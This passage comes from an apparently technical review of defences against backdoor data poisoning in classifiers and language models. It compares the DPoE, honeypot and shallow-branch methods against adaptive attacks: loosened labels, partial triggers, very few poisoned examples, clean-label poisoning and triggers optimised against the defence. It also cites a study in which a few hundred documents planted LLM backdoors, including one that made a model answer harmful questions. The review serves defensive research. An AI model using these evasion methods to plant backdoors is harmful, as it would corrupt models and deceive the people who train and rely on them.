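So far, the trigger has always come with the target label. An attacker can weaken this link by adding the trigger to some examples without changing their labels. Suppose 1,000 negative reviews contain the trigger, and only half of them are relabelled "positive". A weak model that has learned nothing but the trigger would give "positive" a probability of 0.5. If the defence only down-weights examples when this model's confidence is above 0.9, every poisoned review would keep its full weight.

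Tang and colleagues included this among four tests of attacks meant to evade the honeypot. They used a sentence trigger and RoBERTa-base. The table gives attack success in percent.

| Change to the attack | No defence | Honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer poisoned examples | 90.14 | 7.56 |
| Half of the triggered texts keep their correct labels | 93.89 | 18.31 |
| Each poisoned text contains only part of the trigger | 100.00 | 10.23 |
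| All three combined | 91.22 | 24.90 |

The unmodified sentence trigger succeeded 7.71% of the time on SST-2. Reducing the amount of poison did not change that rate, but leaving half the labels unchanged more than doubled it, and doing both tripled it. Some of the backdoor probably remained after the combined attack, since an unpoisoned model in Graf and colleagues' tests put only 10.9% of reviews with a sentence trigger in the target class.

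The honeypot still did better than the 50% calculation suggests. Some of the texts with unchanged labels may already have belonged to the target class, which would make the trigger a better predictor of the label. This could also explain how the undefended model reached 93.89% despite the inconsistent training data.

These tests cover only one easy type of trigger. With biblical style or syntactic triggers, the honeypot starts from an attack success rate of 21–23%, and Tang and colleagues didn't test what happens when the attacker also loosens the labels. They borrowed the three strategies from research on a different kind of defence, so none of them targets the honeypot's position in the network or its loss function. For the first test, they used the fewest poisoned examples that kept the attack's success rate above 90% without the defence, but they don't report that number.

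Some image attacks already use loosened labels. WaNet, which slightly warps images, and Dynamic, which uses image-specific triggers, both add images that contain a trigger but keep their true labels. These make up 20% of the data for WaNet and 10% for Dynamic. Zhu and colleagues say that such images make it harder for their shallow branch to learn the trigger. This may be why their defence stopped both attacks with a two-block branch but failed with one or three blocks. The defence could still stop these attacks, but in far fewer settings.

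### Few poisoned examples

The main model might also learn a trigger from so few examples that the weak model never becomes confident about it. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough in pretraining, although 100 were not. When they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

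This is only indirect evidence about DPoE, because the study included no classifiers with switched labels and no trigger-only models. Its pretraining backdoors made models produce gibberish or switch from English to German, and its fine-tuning backdoors made them answer harmful questions. Anthropic notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. The study still gives a reason to count poisoned examples instead of relying on the poison rate, since a low rate in a very large dataset can still give a weak model thousands to learn from.

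The honeypot seems to need a few hundred poisoned texts, roughly as many as the full models in Souly and colleagues' experiments. On SST-2, a head start of 200 steps, with about 320 poisoned texts, was too short, but 400 steps, with about 640, was long enough. On IMDB, 320 poisoned texts were enough but 160 were not.

If an attacker hides 250 poisoned texts among 100,000, the defender could let the honeypot go through the data several times. But the honeypot would then see many more clean texts for each poisoned one:

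| Poison rate | Poisoned texts seen | Clean texts seen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 640 | 12,160 |
| 0.25% | 640 | 255,360 |

In the second case, the honeypot has 21 times as much opportunity to learn words like "wonderful", and its confidence becomes less reliable for identifying poisoned texts. A long head start isn't harmful in itself. On SST-2, a head start of 2,000 steps, or 64,000 texts, still kept the attack success rate to 5.8%, although about 3,200 of those texts were poisoned.

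The weak model's smaller size may also put it at a disadvantage. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean data they train on. In DPoE, both models train on the same data, so the larger main model would have the advantage. However, pretrained language models tend to learn the task before the trigger, which gives the weak model some time to learn the trigger before the main model does.

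A small number of poisoned examples also makes the defender's job easier in one respect. If 100 poisoned examples were also too few to plant a backdoor in a classifier, a defence facing 250 would need to catch only 60% of them. If 5% of the full SST-2 training set were poisoned, the defence would need to catch 97% of about 3,370 poisoned examples. The real limit for classifiers could be quite different, but this shows why a weak model that misses many rare examples might still be useful.

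The tests at low poison rates are encouraging but don't show whether the defence works with only a few poisoned examples. On a pretrained image transformer, Zhu and colleagues' branch reduced attack success from 97.0% to 1.3% at a poison rate of 1%, but in ImageNet, the dataset they used, 1% is about 12,800 images. A more direct test would fix the number of poisoned texts at a few hundred, add increasing amounts of clean data, and track the trigger-only model's confidence in the poisoned labels. Anthropic calls for defences that work at a constant number of poisoned samples. It also argues that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the poison.

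### Poisoned examples with correct labels

A clean-label attack has no wrong labels, so the defense only has to suppress the shortcut from "cf" to "positive". DPoE's product of experts can already do this, so the noise weight mainly removes good data. The honeypot has no product of experts and must rely on its weights to block the shortcut.

Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, discuss the same difficulty for a different image defence. They train a second model only on how a first model spreads its probability over the labels other than the target. They argue that withholding the target label in a clean-label attack still weakens the link between the trigger and the label, even though that label is correct. The same argument applies to down-weighting, but the lost examples have to be replaced. Huo and Wolter use a small set of trusted images to help restore the model.

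Discarding clean-label poison can remove many correctly labelled images, because these attacks often need a lot of poison. Zhu and colleagues poisoned half of the target class for two such attacks, because poisoning a tenth of it gave success rates of only 48.2% and 1.8%. On CIFAR-10, a perfect detector that discarded all the poison would remove 2,500 correctly labelled images, half of the class's training data.

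Correct labels also make the trigger harder for the trigger-only model to isolate. If a poisoned review contains "wonderful", the model can predict "positive" without learning "cf". The rule may then down-weight the review and suppress the trigger by accident. Poisoned examples whose content is hard to classify, like the distorted images in Turner and colleagues' attack, are more dangerous because the main model is more likely to rely on the trigger. To catch them, the trigger-only model has to learn the trigger. The rule then down-weights hard, correctly labelled examples, from which the main model could have learned the most.

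Zhu and colleagues show on CIFAR-10 that a weak model can still stop clean-label attacks on images. SIG adds a faint wave pattern to each image. Narcissus builds its trigger using public images from outside the dataset, and PCBA, from 2025, also selects which images to poison. The table gives attack success in percent for ResNet-18.

| Defence | SIG | Turner and colleagues' attack | Narcissus | PCBA |
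|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 94.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues' relative-difficulty weight | 16.7 | 1.7 | 24.8 | 74.1 |
| Gao and colleagues' adaptive splitting | 1.1 | 3.0 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues' parallel branch | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The relative-difficulty weight, the closest of these to DPoE's rule, stopped Turner and colleagues' attack almost completely, but PCBA still succeeded three quarters of the time. It also lowered clean accuracy to 81–86%, from 93–95% without a defence. The parallel branch reduced accuracy by at most 1.7 points.

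Zhu and colleagues suggest that some clean-label attacks are weak enough for a defence to stop them by learning only part of the trigger. In their tests, Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded less than 3% of the time with every branch size, including those that failed to stop the WaNet and Dynamic attacks.

When Zhu and colleagues removed the loss that keeps the shallow branch close to what it first learned, SIG's success rate rose from 0% to 80.9%, while BadNets stayed at 0%. They explain that SIG's wave pattern competes with the real features of the target class, so the branch easily loses it. DPoE has no equivalent loss, and its noise weight slows the trigger-only model's learning once that model is confident, so the good image results may not carry over. Liu, Graf and Tang and their colleagues tested their text defences only against attacks that change labels.

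### Attackers who know the defence

Zhu and colleagues also tested three attacks designed against their method. The attacker has the clean dataset and knows the network's architecture, but can't interfere with training after releasing the poisoned data. In each attack, the attacker uses a substitute model to help adjust the triggers.

| Aim of the attack | Success on the substitute model | Success against the defence |
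|---|---|---|
| Slow down learning of the poisoned images | 99.99% | 0.00% |
| Keep the shallow branch from learning them | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| Make their internal representations resemble those of clean images | 80.84% | 1.90% |

In the second attack, the substitute's shallow branch predicted the target label for only 55.6% of the triggered images, so the attack partly worked on the substitute. But when Zhu and colleagues trained a new network with the defence, its shallow branch again learned the trigger first. They conclude that triggers adjusted to one model transfer poorly to another with different random starting weights.

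The high success rates seem to come from the substitute models for which the triggers were adjusted. If the triggers transfer poorly, they might also fail against a new, undefended network, and the low rates in the last column would be weak evidence that the branch works. Training an undefended network from scratch on the same poisoned images would show whether the triggers succeed without the defence.

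Zhu and colleagues leave attackers who control the training process out of scope. They expect that optimised triggers with more complex meaning could be hard for the shallow branch to learn, and plan to work on these next. In text, the rerun of DPoE failed against stylistic triggers that nobody had optimised to defeat it.
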